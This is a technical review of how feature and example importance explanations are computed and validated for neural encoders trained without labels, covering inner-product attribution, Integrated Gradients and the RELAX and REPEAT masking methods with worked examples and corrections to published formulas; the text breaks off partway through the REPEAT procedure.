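# Validating feature and example importance explanations for neural networks trained without labels

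## Why a model without labels is harder to explain

An encoder is a neural network, or the front part of one, that maps an input x, such as a photograph or a heartbeat recording, to a vector of numbers f(x). This vector is called the input's representation, and the space it lies in is the latent space. Engineers often train encoders without labels, so nobody has to mark each photograph "cat" or each heartbeat "abnormal". They then use the representations to search, to group similar items, to flag odd ones, or as the input to a small classifier. Without labels, however, the numbers in the vector have no agreed meaning.

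Several methods explain a trained model by scoring the parts of an input or the training examples according to how much each matters to the representation. These scores are easy to produce but much harder to check, because there are no known correct scores to compare them with, and without labels it is not even obvious what correct scores should measure.

### What the encoder learns from

The simplest case is the autoencoder, which pairs the encoder with a decoder, a second network that maps the representation back to an input. *From the Expectation Maximisation Algorithm to Autoencoded Variational Bayes* (2020) writes the pair as Z = H(X) and X̂ = G(Z). Training brings X̂ as close to X as it can. Z usually has far fewer dimensions than X, so the encoder has to discard most of the input and keep what the decoder needs to reconstruct X.

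Two small autoencoders from *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* make good running examples. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) trained both to test explanation methods. The first compresses a 28 × 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit to four numbers. They added random noise to each of its training images and trained it to recover the clean ones. The second compresses a single heartbeat, recorded at 140 time steps, to 64 numbers.

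Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, replaced the single code with a probability distribution. The encoder of their variational autoencoder (VAE) outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each coordinate. The decoder receives a random draw z = μ(x) + σ(x) ⊙ ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The training loss has two terms, the reconstruction error and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed Gaussian centred at zero. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) justifies the second term by noting that the latent space of a plain autoencoder can have empty regions, where points decode to meaningless output.

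Contrastive learning does without a decoder. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced the best-known version, SimCLR. It takes a batch of N images and makes two random variants of each by cropping, recolouring and blurring. The encoder maps every variant to a representation h, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps h to a vector z. For two variants i and j of the same image the loss is

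ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and τ is a constant. The loss falls when zᵢ and zⱼ point the same way and the other 2(N − 1) vectors in the batch point elsewhere.

After training, engineers usually keep the encoder and discard the rest. The decoder or projection head supplied a training signal, but the later task needs only the representation. In SimCLR, Chen and colleagues found that the layer before the projection head, h, was more than 10% better for classification than the layer after it, z. They conjecture that the contrastive loss removes information from z about whatever the random variants alter. When they added rotation to the training variants, a small network could recover an image's rotation from h 67.6% of the time but from z only 25.6% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. So the encoder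 is what needs explaining, but the loss that trained it depends on a part that has been discarded. This causes problems for some of the methods that score training examples.

### Scores for features and scores for examples

A post-hoc explanation is computed for a finished model without altering it. Feature importance gives each part of one input a score. A heartbeat gets 140 scores, one per time step, and high scores at steps 60 to 80 would mean that the representation depends mostly on that stretch.

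Example importance instead scores every training example. For a handwritten 9, it ranks the training images by how much each matters to the 9's representation. Some methods derive the ranking from training gradients, others from distances in the latent space. Such rankings can be useful in practice. In *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation*, Zarvandi, Timothy and colleagues (2025) express a representation through influential unlabelled training examples. They used this on a census-style dataset of a million people to show that the encoder relied on demographic proxies for income.

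### No coordinate to point at

Nearly all standard feature importance methods explain one number. If the model was trained with labels, the user chooses that number. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe an idealised prostate cancer model with two outputs, the probability of death with treatment and the probability without it. Because each output has a known meaning, a doctor can ask which patient features drive either probability, or drive the difference between them, which is the effect of the treatment.

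The coordinates of an encoder's output have no names, and no axis is special. Suppose a heartbeat encoder has two coordinates, where h₁ depends only on the first half of the beat and h₂ only on the second half. Rotating the latent space can give new coordinates 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ and −0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂, which moves a beat at (3, 4) to (5, 0). The rotation preserves every distance and angle between representations, so any clustering or search based on them gives identical results. But the first coordinate now depends on the whole beat instead of only the first half, so its explanation changes because of an arbitrary choice of axes.

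Crabbé and van der Schaar's digit autoencoder is a real example. Its encoder ends with a plain linear layer, and its decoder begins with one. The first layer can apply any rotation and the second can undo it, so for every rotation there is another network with exactly the same reconstructions but different coordinates.

The argument has limits. The encoder in SimCLR is a ResNet, a common image network whose outputs are never negative, so it could not produce most rotated versions of its own latent space. A VAE uses noise with a separate width along each axis, and a rotation would generally not preserve this structure. The coordinates in these models are therefore not entirely arbitrary, though they still have no known meaning. Some newer training methods instead discourage any preferred axis. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (Domb, 2026) analyses a training term that pushes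 the encoder's outputs towards an isotropic Gaussian, a distribution that has the same spread in every direction.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* that giving the axes meaning during training requires either concept labels for every training example or changes to the training that the engineer may not want. They instead choose an "explanation target function", a rule that turns the vector into one number, and explain that number. Crabbé and van der Schaar's rule, for instance, is the inner product of the original input's representation with that of the altered input. Different rules can give different scores for the same encoder and input.

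### The borrowed methods

Once there is a single-number function g, the methods designed for labelled models apply without modification. Most of them need a baseline b, the input that stands for "nothing there". Crabbé and van der Schaar used a black image for digits, the average normal beat for heartbeats and a blurred copy of the picture for colour photographs. Writing aᵢ for the score of feature i, the five methods that matter most here are these:

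- Saliency is the gradient of g at the input: aᵢ = ∂g/∂xᵢ(x).
- Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input: aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα.
- Gradient SHAP averages the same quantity over many baselines and random points on the line: aᵢ = E[(xᵢ − bᵢ) ∂g/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b))], with b drawn from a set of baselines and α uniform between 0 and 1. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) draws the baselines from the training data. Common versions also add Gaussian noise to the input, as *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes.
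- DeepLIFT, from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), works backwards through the layers and divides the difference between each neuron's activation on x and on b among its inputs, under the rule that Σᵢ aᵢ = g(x) − g(b).
- *RISE* (2018) covers random parts of the image with masks M and needs no gradients: aᵢ = E[g(x ⊙ M) Mᵢ] / E[Mᵢ]. Apart from some smoothing of the masks, this is the average output over the masks that keep pixel i, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows.

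A table in Crabbé and van der Schaar's appendix mistakenly shows the line in Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP starting at x and running away from the baseline. Anyone coding from that table would get wrong scores. Crabbé and van der Schaar ran their experiments with Captum, a public software library, so the error probably did not affect their results.

The plain gradient can give a feature no credit for an output that it alone produced. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a one-variable function, g(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat afterwards, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero, and so is the saliency score. Integrated Gradients with baseline 0 instead averages the gradient between 0 and 2. The slope is 1 on the first half of that interval and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying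 by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output.

That match is an instance of completeness, the property that the scores sum to the output minus a constant: Σᵢ aᵢ = g(x) − a₀. The constant is g(b) for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, and the average of g over the baselines for Gradient SHAP without the added noise. Saliency and RISE lack this property. If g is constant, no pixel matters, but the RISE formula still gives every pixel that constant as its score, so only the differences between pixels' scores are meaningful.

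Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs, so it doesn't guarantee that an explanation is correct. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, while Shapley–Shubik, a rival method from economics, attributes half to each variable. Both divisions are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it somewhat subjective to prefer one. They argued for Integrated Gradients from further axioms, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It proposes new sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies, but these support the method only for a reader who accepts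 them.

A feature's score is zero wherever its value xᵢ equals the baseline bᵢ, because the score includes the factor (xᵢ − bᵢ). *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) warns of this problem for black baselines. For example, a gap at the top distinguishes many 4s from 9s, but with a black baseline the dark pixels in that gap receive no importance, however much the encoder depends on them.

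### Looking right and being right

The same arithmetic tends to make the heat map convincing to people. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients can highlight only the strokes of the digit, even if the encoder's weights are random.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model depends on. They imagine a text classifier with a rigged explainer that highlights random content words when the classifier is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the highlights don't show what the classifier relied on. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when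 a judge reads it alongside a model's prediction of reoffending.

A test based on human judgement can also reject a faithful explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly where the scores also highlight the leaf underneath. A test that counts the scores inside a hand-drawn box around the butterfly would mark the leaf as an error, though the network may well have used it. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure those degrees. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, treats validation as an open problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different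 results.

Any test of an encoder's explanations must therefore specify which output the scores explain and which change to the model's input or training data would prove them wrong. In a heartbeat recording, time steps 60 to 80 may matter most to one coordinate of the representation but not to the distance between two beats. Once the tester has chosen the output, the claim that those steps matter most implies that replacing them with values from the average normal beat should change the output more than doing the same to randomly chosen steps. To test example importance, the tester removes the top-ranked training images, trains the model again, and compares the effect with that of removing random images. The choice of output matters here too, because the new encoder may have learned a rotated latent space, which would move every representation even if the removed images were unimportant.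 The autoencoder's reconstruction error on the image being explained does not depend on the rotation, so it is a safer number to compare.

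## Feature importance from the inner product of two representations

Crabbé and van der Schaar derive their scoring rule from an ordinary classifier, whose outputs do have names. A classifier with k classes gives an input x the probabilities p₁(x), …, pₖ(x). People usually explain only one of these, either the correct class or the most probable one. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest explaining every class and weighting each explanation by the class's probability:

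sᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ(x) aᵢ(pⱼ, x)

Here aᵢ(pⱼ, x) is the score that a method such as Integrated Gradients gives to feature i when it explains pⱼ. Suppose a photograph has a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", and one pixel scores 2 for cat and −1 for dog. Its combined score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8. If one class has a probability close to 1, the combined score is almost the same as the score for that class alone.

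Done this way, a classifier with a thousand classes needs a thousand explanations per photograph. There is a shortcut if the method is linear, meaning that its scores for a weighted sum of functions are the same weighted sum of its scores for each function. The user can then add up the outputs first and explain the total once:

sᵢ = aᵢ(g_x, x), where g_x(x′) = Σⱼ pⱼ(x) pⱼ(x′)

The weights pⱼ(x) stay fixed at their values for the original input, while x′ varies.

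The algebra works for any list of outputs, so Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the class probabilities with the coordinates of the representation. The function becomes

g_x(x′) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) fⱼ(x′) = ⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩

which is the inner product of the original representation with the representation of an altered input. The inner-product score of feature i is the score that a linear method gives it when explaining this function.

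The analogy with class probabilities is loose. Probabilities are never negative and sum to 1, so the first formula is a true average, whereas a latent coordinate can be negative or arbitrarily large. Crabbé and van der Schaar acknowledge that the coordinates are not probabilities and defend the weights with an argument about inactive neurons. That argument holds for some encoders but not others.

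### Computing the scores

The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the encoder on x and store f(x) as a fixed list of numbers.
2. Define a function that runs the encoder on any x′ and returns the inner product of the result with the stored list.
3. Give this function and x to the attribution method, along with a baseline if the method needs one.

*Label-Free XAI*, Crabbé's code library for the paper, implements the inner product as a wrapper around the encoder. Its demonstration runs Integrated Gradients on an autoencoder for digit images, with a black image as the baseline. A single call handles a whole batch of images and takes about as much compute as explaining one class of a classifier.

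Step 1 matters because the method should treat f(x) as a constant and differentiate only with respect to x′. If the software also differentiates f(x), every saliency score doubles, which leaves the ranking of features unchanged. But Integrated Gradients then explains ‖f(x′)‖² instead of the inner product, which can change the ranking.

Saliency, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and RISE are all linear, because derivatives, integrals and averages are linear. Taking the absolute value of the gradient, as people often do for heat maps, breaks linearity. The code still runs, but its output is no longer the weighted sum of the explanations for each coordinate.

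### A three-feature example

Take a linear encoder with three input features and two latent coordinates, f(x) = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃, with w₁ = (2, 0), w₂ = (1, −2) and w₃ = (0, 2). For the input (1, 1, 1) the representation is (3, 0), so

g_x(x′) = 3(2x₁′ + x₂′) = 6x₁′ + 3x₂′

The gradient is (6, 3, 0) everywhere. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients multiplies each component by a distance of 1, so the scores are 6, 3 and 0.

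In a linear encoder with a zero baseline, feature i contributes xᵢwᵢ to the representation, and its score, xᵢ⟨wᵢ, f(x)⟩, measures how far that contribution moves the representation in the direction of f(x). Feature 3's contribution is perpendicular to f(x), so the feature scores zero even though replacing it with the baseline would change the representation.

It helps to split the scores further. Since f(x) is the sum of the three features' contributions, each score is a sum of terms xᵢxⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩, one for each feature j:

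| | with feature 1 | with feature 2 | with feature 3 | score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Feature 2 | 2 | 5 | −4 | 3 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | −4 | 4 | 0 |

Feature 3 contributes 4 by itself and loses 4 because feature 2 moves the second coordinate in the opposite direction. A score of zero can therefore mean either that a feature has no effect or that another feature cancels it. A reader can distinguish these cases from the table but not from the three scores alone. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) computes tables of this kind for pairs of sentences, replacing the fixed vectors wᵢ with gradients averaged along a path from a reference input.

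### What the scores sum to

If the underlying method is complete, its scores sum to g_x(x) − a₀ for some constant a₀. Since g_x(x) = ⟨f(x), f(x)⟩, it follows immediately that

Σᵢ sᵢ = ‖f(x)‖² − a₀

In the example, the baseline's representation is (0, 0), so the constant is zero and the scores sum to ‖(3, 0)‖² = 9. Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that their result holds for networks with bias terms, the constants added inside each layer. An earlier result for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output value backwards through the network, required those terms to be zero.

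The word "constant" is slightly misleading because, with Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT, its value g_x(b) = ⟨f(x), f(b)⟩ changes with the input being explained. The total importance is therefore ⟨f(x), f(x) − f(b)⟩.

This total can be negative. If f(x) = (1, 0) and f(b) = (5, 0), the scores sum to 1 − 5 = −4. The two representations are a distance of 4 apart, but the features responsible for most of that difference get negative scores, so sorting the features from highest to lowest score puts them at the bottom.

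### Why rotating the axes changes nothing

An orthogonal transformation T is a rotation, a reflection or a reordering of the axes. Such transformations preserve inner products, so

⟨T f(x), T f(x′)⟩ = ⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩

The original encoder and the rotated one therefore have the same function g_x, and any attribution method gives them the same scores. This part of the argument doesn't need linearity. For the heartbeat encoder whose representation (3, 4) became (5, 0) after a rotation, g_x is 3h₁ + 4h₂ before the rotation and 5(0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂) = 3h₁ + 4h₂ after it.

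Methods that explain the coordinates separately and then combine the results can lack this property. *MEDALLION* (2026) trains an encoder to reproduce an existing low-dimensional embedding, runs Integrated Gradients on each coordinate, and sums the absolute values for each feature. In the three-feature example, this gives scores of 2, 3 and 2, so feature 2 ranks first. Rotating the latent space by 45 degrees makes all three scores equal, at 2√2 ≈ 2.83.

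Adding squares instead of absolute values would fix this. The sums are 4, 5 and 4, the diagonal of the table above, whatever the rotation. Both versions also improve on the inner product because feature 2 can no longer cancel feature 3's contribution. However, neither version's scores sum to ‖f(x)‖², and both versions need one explanation per coordinate, which takes a lot of computation for an encoder with 512 coordinates.

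### Three limits derived from the definition

The following limits are derivations from the formula for g_x and do not come from experiments.

**Unit-length representations.** The gradient of g_x at the original input is

∂g_x/∂x′ᵢ (x) = ⟨f(x), ∂f/∂xᵢ(x)⟩ = ½ ∂‖f(x)‖²/∂xᵢ

Saliency with the inner product therefore measures only whether a small change to a feature makes the representation longer or shorter. If the encoder normalises every output to length 1, the length never changes, so every saliency score is zero and any heat map comes from rounding errors. Möller and colleagues note that sentence encoders typically normalise their representations this way.

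Integrated Gradients can still work, because it also uses gradients at points away from x. For example, an encoder with one input feature and f(x) = (cos x, sin x) always outputs a vector of length 1. At x = π/2 with baseline b = 0, the inner product is g_x(x′) = cos(x′ − π/2). Its slope is zero at x′ = x, but it rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, so Integrated Gradients gives a score of 1. In general, the scores sum to one minus the cosine of the angle between f(x) and f(b).

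Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) faced a related problem in *HiLRP*, which uses a version of layer-wise relevance propagation to explain the cosine between the representations of an image and its mirror image. Rescaling a representation doesn't change its cosine with another, which forces the relevance scores to sum to zero even when the individual scores are not zero. They solve this by treating the lengths in the cosine's denominator as constants during the backward pass.

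The same trick would give non-zero saliency scores for a unit-length encoder, but it would change what they explain. If z(x) is the vector before normalisation, treating its length as constant turns the gradient into that of log ‖z(x)‖. The heat map would then show which pixels affect the length of z(x), which normalisation removes.

**An added constant.** Suppose another encoder outputs f(x) + c, with the same vector c for every input. All distances between representations stay the same, so any clustering based on distance does too. But the inner product becomes

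⟨f(x) + c, f(x′) + c⟩ = ⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩ + ⟨c, f(x′)⟩ + terms without x′

and each feature's score changes by its importance for ⟨c, f(x′)⟩. In the three-feature example, adding c = (0, 3) changes the Integrated Gradients scores from 6, 3 and 0 to 6, −3 and 6. Feature 3 goes from last place to a tie for first, although the total is still 9. Adding c = (−3, 0) instead puts the representation at the origin, and all three scores become zero.

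This is a serious problem for the digit autoencoder. Its encoder's last layer can add any constant to the representation, and its decoder's first layer can subtract that constant without affecting the reconstructions. The problem matters less for encoders whose users compare representations by angle, because the origin then has a meaning and moving it changes the search results as well.

Möller and colleagues wanted the scores for a pair of sentences to sum to the model's similarity score, which requires the reference input to have a representation of zero. They therefore subtracted the reference's representation from all representations. This changed the model's similarities, so they had to fine-tune the model. They also replaced the cosine with a plain inner product during this training, because a zero vector cannot be scaled to length 1. On a sentence similarity benchmark where 100 means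 perfect rank correlation with the labels, their best adjusted model scored 85.9, compared with 87.6 for its standard counterpart. According to *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a later approximate version works on unmodified models and correlates well enough with the exact one.

Someone who only wants feature scores for one input has an easier way out. They can leave the encoder alone and explain the function

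⟨f(x) − f(b), f(x′) − f(b)⟩

A constant added to f cancels in both differences. The Integrated Gradients scores now sum to ‖f(x) − f(b)‖², which is never negative. They equal the row sums of Möller and colleagues' table when both inputs are x and the reference is b. Saliency also no longer has to be zero for encoders with unit-length outputs, but, like Integrated Gradients, it now depends on the choice of baseline.

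**Rescaled axes.** A decoder can undo a stretch of the latent space as easily as a rotation, but only the stretch changes the inner product. If the encoder multiplies coordinate j by dⱼ, that coordinate's contribution to g_x is multiplied by dⱼ².

For the input (1, 1, 1) in the running example, rescaling the second coordinate has no effect, because that coordinate of f(x) is zero. But for the input (1, 1, 2), the representation is (3, 2) and the scores are 6, −1 and 8. Halving the second coordinate changes the scores to 6, 2 and 2, so the top feature changes from feature 3 to feature 1. A decoder that first doubles the second coordinate would produce the same reconstructions as before.

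Whether this is a fault depends on how people use the representation. Rescaling an axis changes distances, so someone who clusters the representations should expect the explanation to change too, but someone who only feeds them to a decoder should not. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove invariance for transformations that preserve the inner product. This covers only a small part of the digit autoencoder's freedom, since it can compensate for any invertible linear transformation combined with any added constant. Their training procedure included a slight penalty on large weights, which favours some of these equivalent networks over others, but only because their weights are smaller. VAEs have less of this freedom because of the Gaussian term in their training loss.

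The definition allows any inner product, and a different one would remove the dependence on scale. If the covariance matrix C of the representations over the training data is invertible, then f(x)ᵀ C⁻¹ f(x′) stays the same under every invertible linear transformation of the latent space. Subtracting f(b) as before also removes the effect of added constants. But C⁻¹ amplifies directions in which the representations hardly vary, and these may contain mostly noise.

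### Do inactive neurons justify the weights?

Crabbé and van der Schaar defend weighting each coordinate by its own value because, they argue, a coordinate is usually a neuron's output. They say that with typical activation functions such as ReLU or the sigmoid, an inactive neuron outputs zero and so contributes nothing to the score, while a more active neuron contributes more.

This is reasonable for their SimCLR encoder, whose outputs, as Lin and colleagues note, come from ReLU and so are never negative. Zero is then the lowest possible value and a natural definition of "inactive". Even for this encoder, a neuron may be inactive because of a feature that the explanation should identify. Suppose one coordinate is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and both features equal 1. The coordinate is zero, so it has no weight in g_x. Replacing x₂ with a baseline of 0 raises the coordinate to 1, so x₂ was suppressing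 it, but the inner product assigns x₂ no importance for this effect.

The defence does not apply to the digit autoencoder, because its architecture table lists no activation function after the encoder's final layer. The four coordinates can be positive or negative, and zero is an arbitrary point on the scale, since changing the layer's bias would change which inputs produce it. Similarly, the second coordinate in the three-feature encoder is zero because contributions of −2 and +2 cancel, so it would be odd to call it inactive.

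The heartbeat encoder is a third case. Its representation is the final output of an LSTM, a network that reads the recording one time step at a time. The outputs lie between −1 and 1, so zero is the middle of the range. A zero can mean that the network has blocked the signal, much as if the neuron were inactive, or that positive and negative contributions cancel out.

The defence therefore clearly suits only one of the three encoders. The scores may still be useful for the other two, since masking the top-ranked features moved the representation more than masking random ones in all three encoders. But this result does not show that a coordinate's value is the right weight for it.

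## Feature importance from masking and from chosen comparison sets

*RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2021) hides random parts of an image, encodes what is left and takes the cosine between the result and the representation of the full image. Unlike the inner product, the cosine depends only on the angle between the two representations, not on their lengths. A pixel scores highly if the cosine tends to stay high when that pixel is visible.

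Saliency would give every pixel a score of zero here, as it does for unit-length representations, because the cosine is at its maximum at the original image. Masking avoids this because it changes the image a lot. It also uses only the encoder's output, so Wickstrøm and colleagues could explain HOG, an older hand-designed method that turns an image into a vector without a neural network. For a photograph of a cat on a staircase, the map highlighted a cord running along the stairs more than the cat.

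### The RELAX score

Let h = f(x) be the original representation, let M be a mask with a value between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible) for each pixel, and let h̄ = f(x ⊙ M). The importance of pixel i is

Rᵢ = E[s(h, h̄) Mᵢ]

where s is the cosine. To make a mask for a 224 × 224 image, RELAX draws a 7 × 7 grid of zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to 256 × 256 and crops a random window of the right size. By default, the code that Wickstrøm and colleagues released hides each cell with probability 0.5. Drawing each pixel's mask value separately failed, because such masks never hide a whole region.

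The published formula estimates this expectation by adding up the products over N masks and dividing by N. The algorithm behind all the experiments instead divides by the sum of the values that the N masks gave to that pixel:

R̂ᵢ = Σₙ s(h, h̄ₙ) Mᵢ(n) / Σₙ Mᵢ(n)

This is better than dividing by N, which raises a pixel's score whenever the random masks show it more often than its neighbours. As with RISE, only the differences between pixels' scores are informative.

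The three-feature encoder from the previous section shows what the score rewards. For the input (1, 1, 1), the representation is (3, 0). There are seven ways to keep at least one feature:

| Visible features | Representation | Cosine with (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (1, −2) | 0.45 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (3, −2) | 0.83 |
| 1 and 3 | (2, 2) | 0.71 |
| 2 and 3 | (1, 0) | 1 |
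| all | (3, 0) | 1 |

Feature 1's score is the average of the four rows that include it, 0.88. Feature 2 gets 0.82 and feature 3 gets 0.68, the same order as with the inner product. But although feature 1 ranks highest, hiding it alone leaves the cosine at 1, so the direction doesn't change. Hiding feature 2 alone lowers the cosine to 0.71, and hiding feature 3 alone lowers it to 0.83. RELAX averages over masks that hide about half the image, so it gives higher scores to features that preserve the direction when much of the rest is missing. It doesn't measure the effect of removing one region from an otherwise intact image.

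### What the variance measures

RELAX also gives each pixel an uncertainty:

Uᵢ = E[(s(h, h̄) − Rᵢ)² Mᵢ]

The *RELAX* preprint defined it as the variance of s(h, h̄)Mᵢ, which did not match the estimator printed below. The journal version (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2023) corrected the definition.

Using more masks would not reduce the uncertainty, despite its name, because it is a variance that measures how much the cosine depends on which other features are visible. In the three-feature example, the cosines behind the three scores have variances of 0.015, 0.051 and 0.167, even though these are calculated from the complete list of masks and so have no sampling error. The variance also tends to be low where importance is high, because the cosine cannot exceed 1 and has little room to vary when a pixel keeps it close to 1. In a photograph of two birds, Wickstrøm and colleagues found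 the lowest uncertainty on the bird in the foreground, slightly higher uncertainty on the bird behind it and the highest elsewhere.

U-RELAX, the filtered version of RELAX, keeps a pixel's score if its uncertainty Uᵢ is below a threshold ε and otherwise sets it to zero. RELAX tests the mean and the median of U over the image, each multiplied by a constant γ, as values for ε, and uses the median with γ = 1. This sets the scores of half the pixels in every image to zero, however uncertain the map is overall.

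### How many masks are enough

Wickstrøm and colleagues prove that if the cosine lies between 0 and 1, as it does for encoders with non-negative outputs, then

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

masks are enough to keep the probability of an error of t or more below δ. They used 3,000 masks and wrote that this ensures an error below 0.01 with probability 0.99. It doesn't. The formula gives ln(200)/0.0002, or about 26,500 masks. With 3,000, the guaranteed error is about 0.03. The main text of the journal version repeats the mistake.

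The guarantee would allow an error of 0.03, which is larger than the gap between the most and least important pixels in one photograph. *REPEAT*, a follow-up paper by Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, plots the RELAX score of every pixel in that photograph, and all the scores lie between about 0.79 and 0.81. The guarantee also covers only one pixel at a time, and it applies to the version that divides by N, which the experiments did not use.

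In practice, the maps' measured error over ten photographs was far below the bound, and repeating the experiments with new masks typically changed the results by a few tenths of a percentage point. So 3,000 masks may well be enough, but the evidence for this comes from the measurements, not the theorem.

Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024), in *REPEAT*, proposed a tighter bound, which multiplies the required number of masks by b − a, the difference between the largest and smallest cosine. They observed cosines between 0.5 and 0.84 on 1,000 photographs and concluded that 1,258 masks give an error of at most 0.035 with probability 0.95. With a range of 0.84 − 0.5 = 0.34, their formula gives about 512. But the range should be 0.84, because RELAX averages the cosine times the mask value, which can be 0. That gives about 1,265 masks, so their number is roughly right, though their argument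 for it is wrong. They then accepted an error of 0.04 and used about 1,000 masks. The bound is not guaranteed to hold for a new image, which could produce a cosine outside the observed range.

### Comparisons with gradient methods

Wickstrøm and colleagues tested RELAX on three ResNet50 encoders: one trained with labels, one trained with SimCLR and one trained with SwAV, which learns by matching variants of an image to shared clusters. They drew 1,000 photographs each from VOC and COCO, two collections in which people have marked the objects. One of their tests, the pointing game, counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls on any marked object. For the SimCLR encoder, the results in the journal version were:

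| Method | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| RELAX | 85.2% | 68.7% |
| U-RELAX | 85.0% | 68.6% |
| Saliency | 75.9% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 57.0% | 47.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 48.2% | 32.9% |

Grad-CAM builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network. The preprint swaps the journal version's VOC and COCO labels, but the later results in *REPEAT* fit the journal's labels.

The gradient methods were at a disadvantage in this comparison. Wickstrøm and colleagues averaged the gradients of all coordinates, which amounts to explaining the sum of the coordinates. Positive and negative effects can cancel in that sum, and rotating the axes changes it. In *REPEAT* they used the inner product instead, and the gap narrowed for one method, guided backpropagation, a version of saliency that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. On VOC with a ResNet50, it matched RELAX's localisation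 score of 0.86. With a Vision Transformer, a different type of image network, it scored 0.47 while RELAX scored 0.85.

Localisation, like the box around the butterfly, measures plausibility, so a low score does not show whether the explanation or the encoder is at fault. Wickstrøm, Østmo and colleagues faced this problem in *A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (2022), where they used RELAX on encoders that search for similar CT scans of the liver. For an encoder trained on everyday photographs, only 5% of the top-ranked pixels fell on the liver. Their own encoder, which they trained further on CT scans without labels, reached 16.2%. They attributed the low figure to the first encoder rather than to RELAX, concluding that the encoder relied on hard edges such as the spine, which would explain why some of the scans it retrieved contained no liver.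 For one query, their own encoder retrieved the right scans by using the kidneys. Their reading is reasonable, but it judges the encoder by the same kind of score that the original RELAX experiments used to judge the explanation.

RELAX also reports a faithfulness test, which checks whether the pixels' scores correlate with the uncertainty of a classifier's predictions. For the SimCLR encoder, RELAX scored 20.2, U-RELAX 22.9 and the best gradient method, Grad-CAM, 18.6. However, Grad-CAM beat RELAX on the encoder trained with labels, and the U-RELAX filter lowered the score on SwAV from 21.3 to 18.3. The bigger problem is that the classifier was AlexNet, a separate network with its own weights. A map could describe the SimCLR encoder perfectly and still score badly because AlexNet uses different parts of the image. The result shows that RELAX finds regions that are useful for recognising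 objects in general, but it doesn't show what the encoder depends on.

The user study had 13 participants, some with and some without knowledge of machine learning. For each of ten VOC photographs, they saw six maps in random order and picked the one that agreed most with how they would explain the important content. Of the 130 votes, RELAX received 79, U-RELAX 29, three versions of saliency 21 in total, and a random map 1. Some participants said they preferred maps that covered the object over maps that traced its edges. The question was about the photograph and did not mention the encoder, so the votes again measure plausibility.

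### Whether a pixel is certainly important

*REPEAT* starts from a fair complaint about RELAX's variance. Suppose any pixel with a score above 2 counts as important, and two pixels score 5.6 ± 0.1 and 5.6 ± 1.2. The second score varies more, but both pixels are clearly important. REPEAT estimates this kind of certainty directly:

1. Run RELAX ten times with new masks each time.
2. In each run k, set Iᵢ(k) to 1 if pixel i scores at least the average of that map, and to 0 otherwise.
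3. Divide each score by the highest score in its map, A(k), and average over the K = 10 runs: p̄ᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ Iᵢ(k) Rᵢ(k)/A(k).
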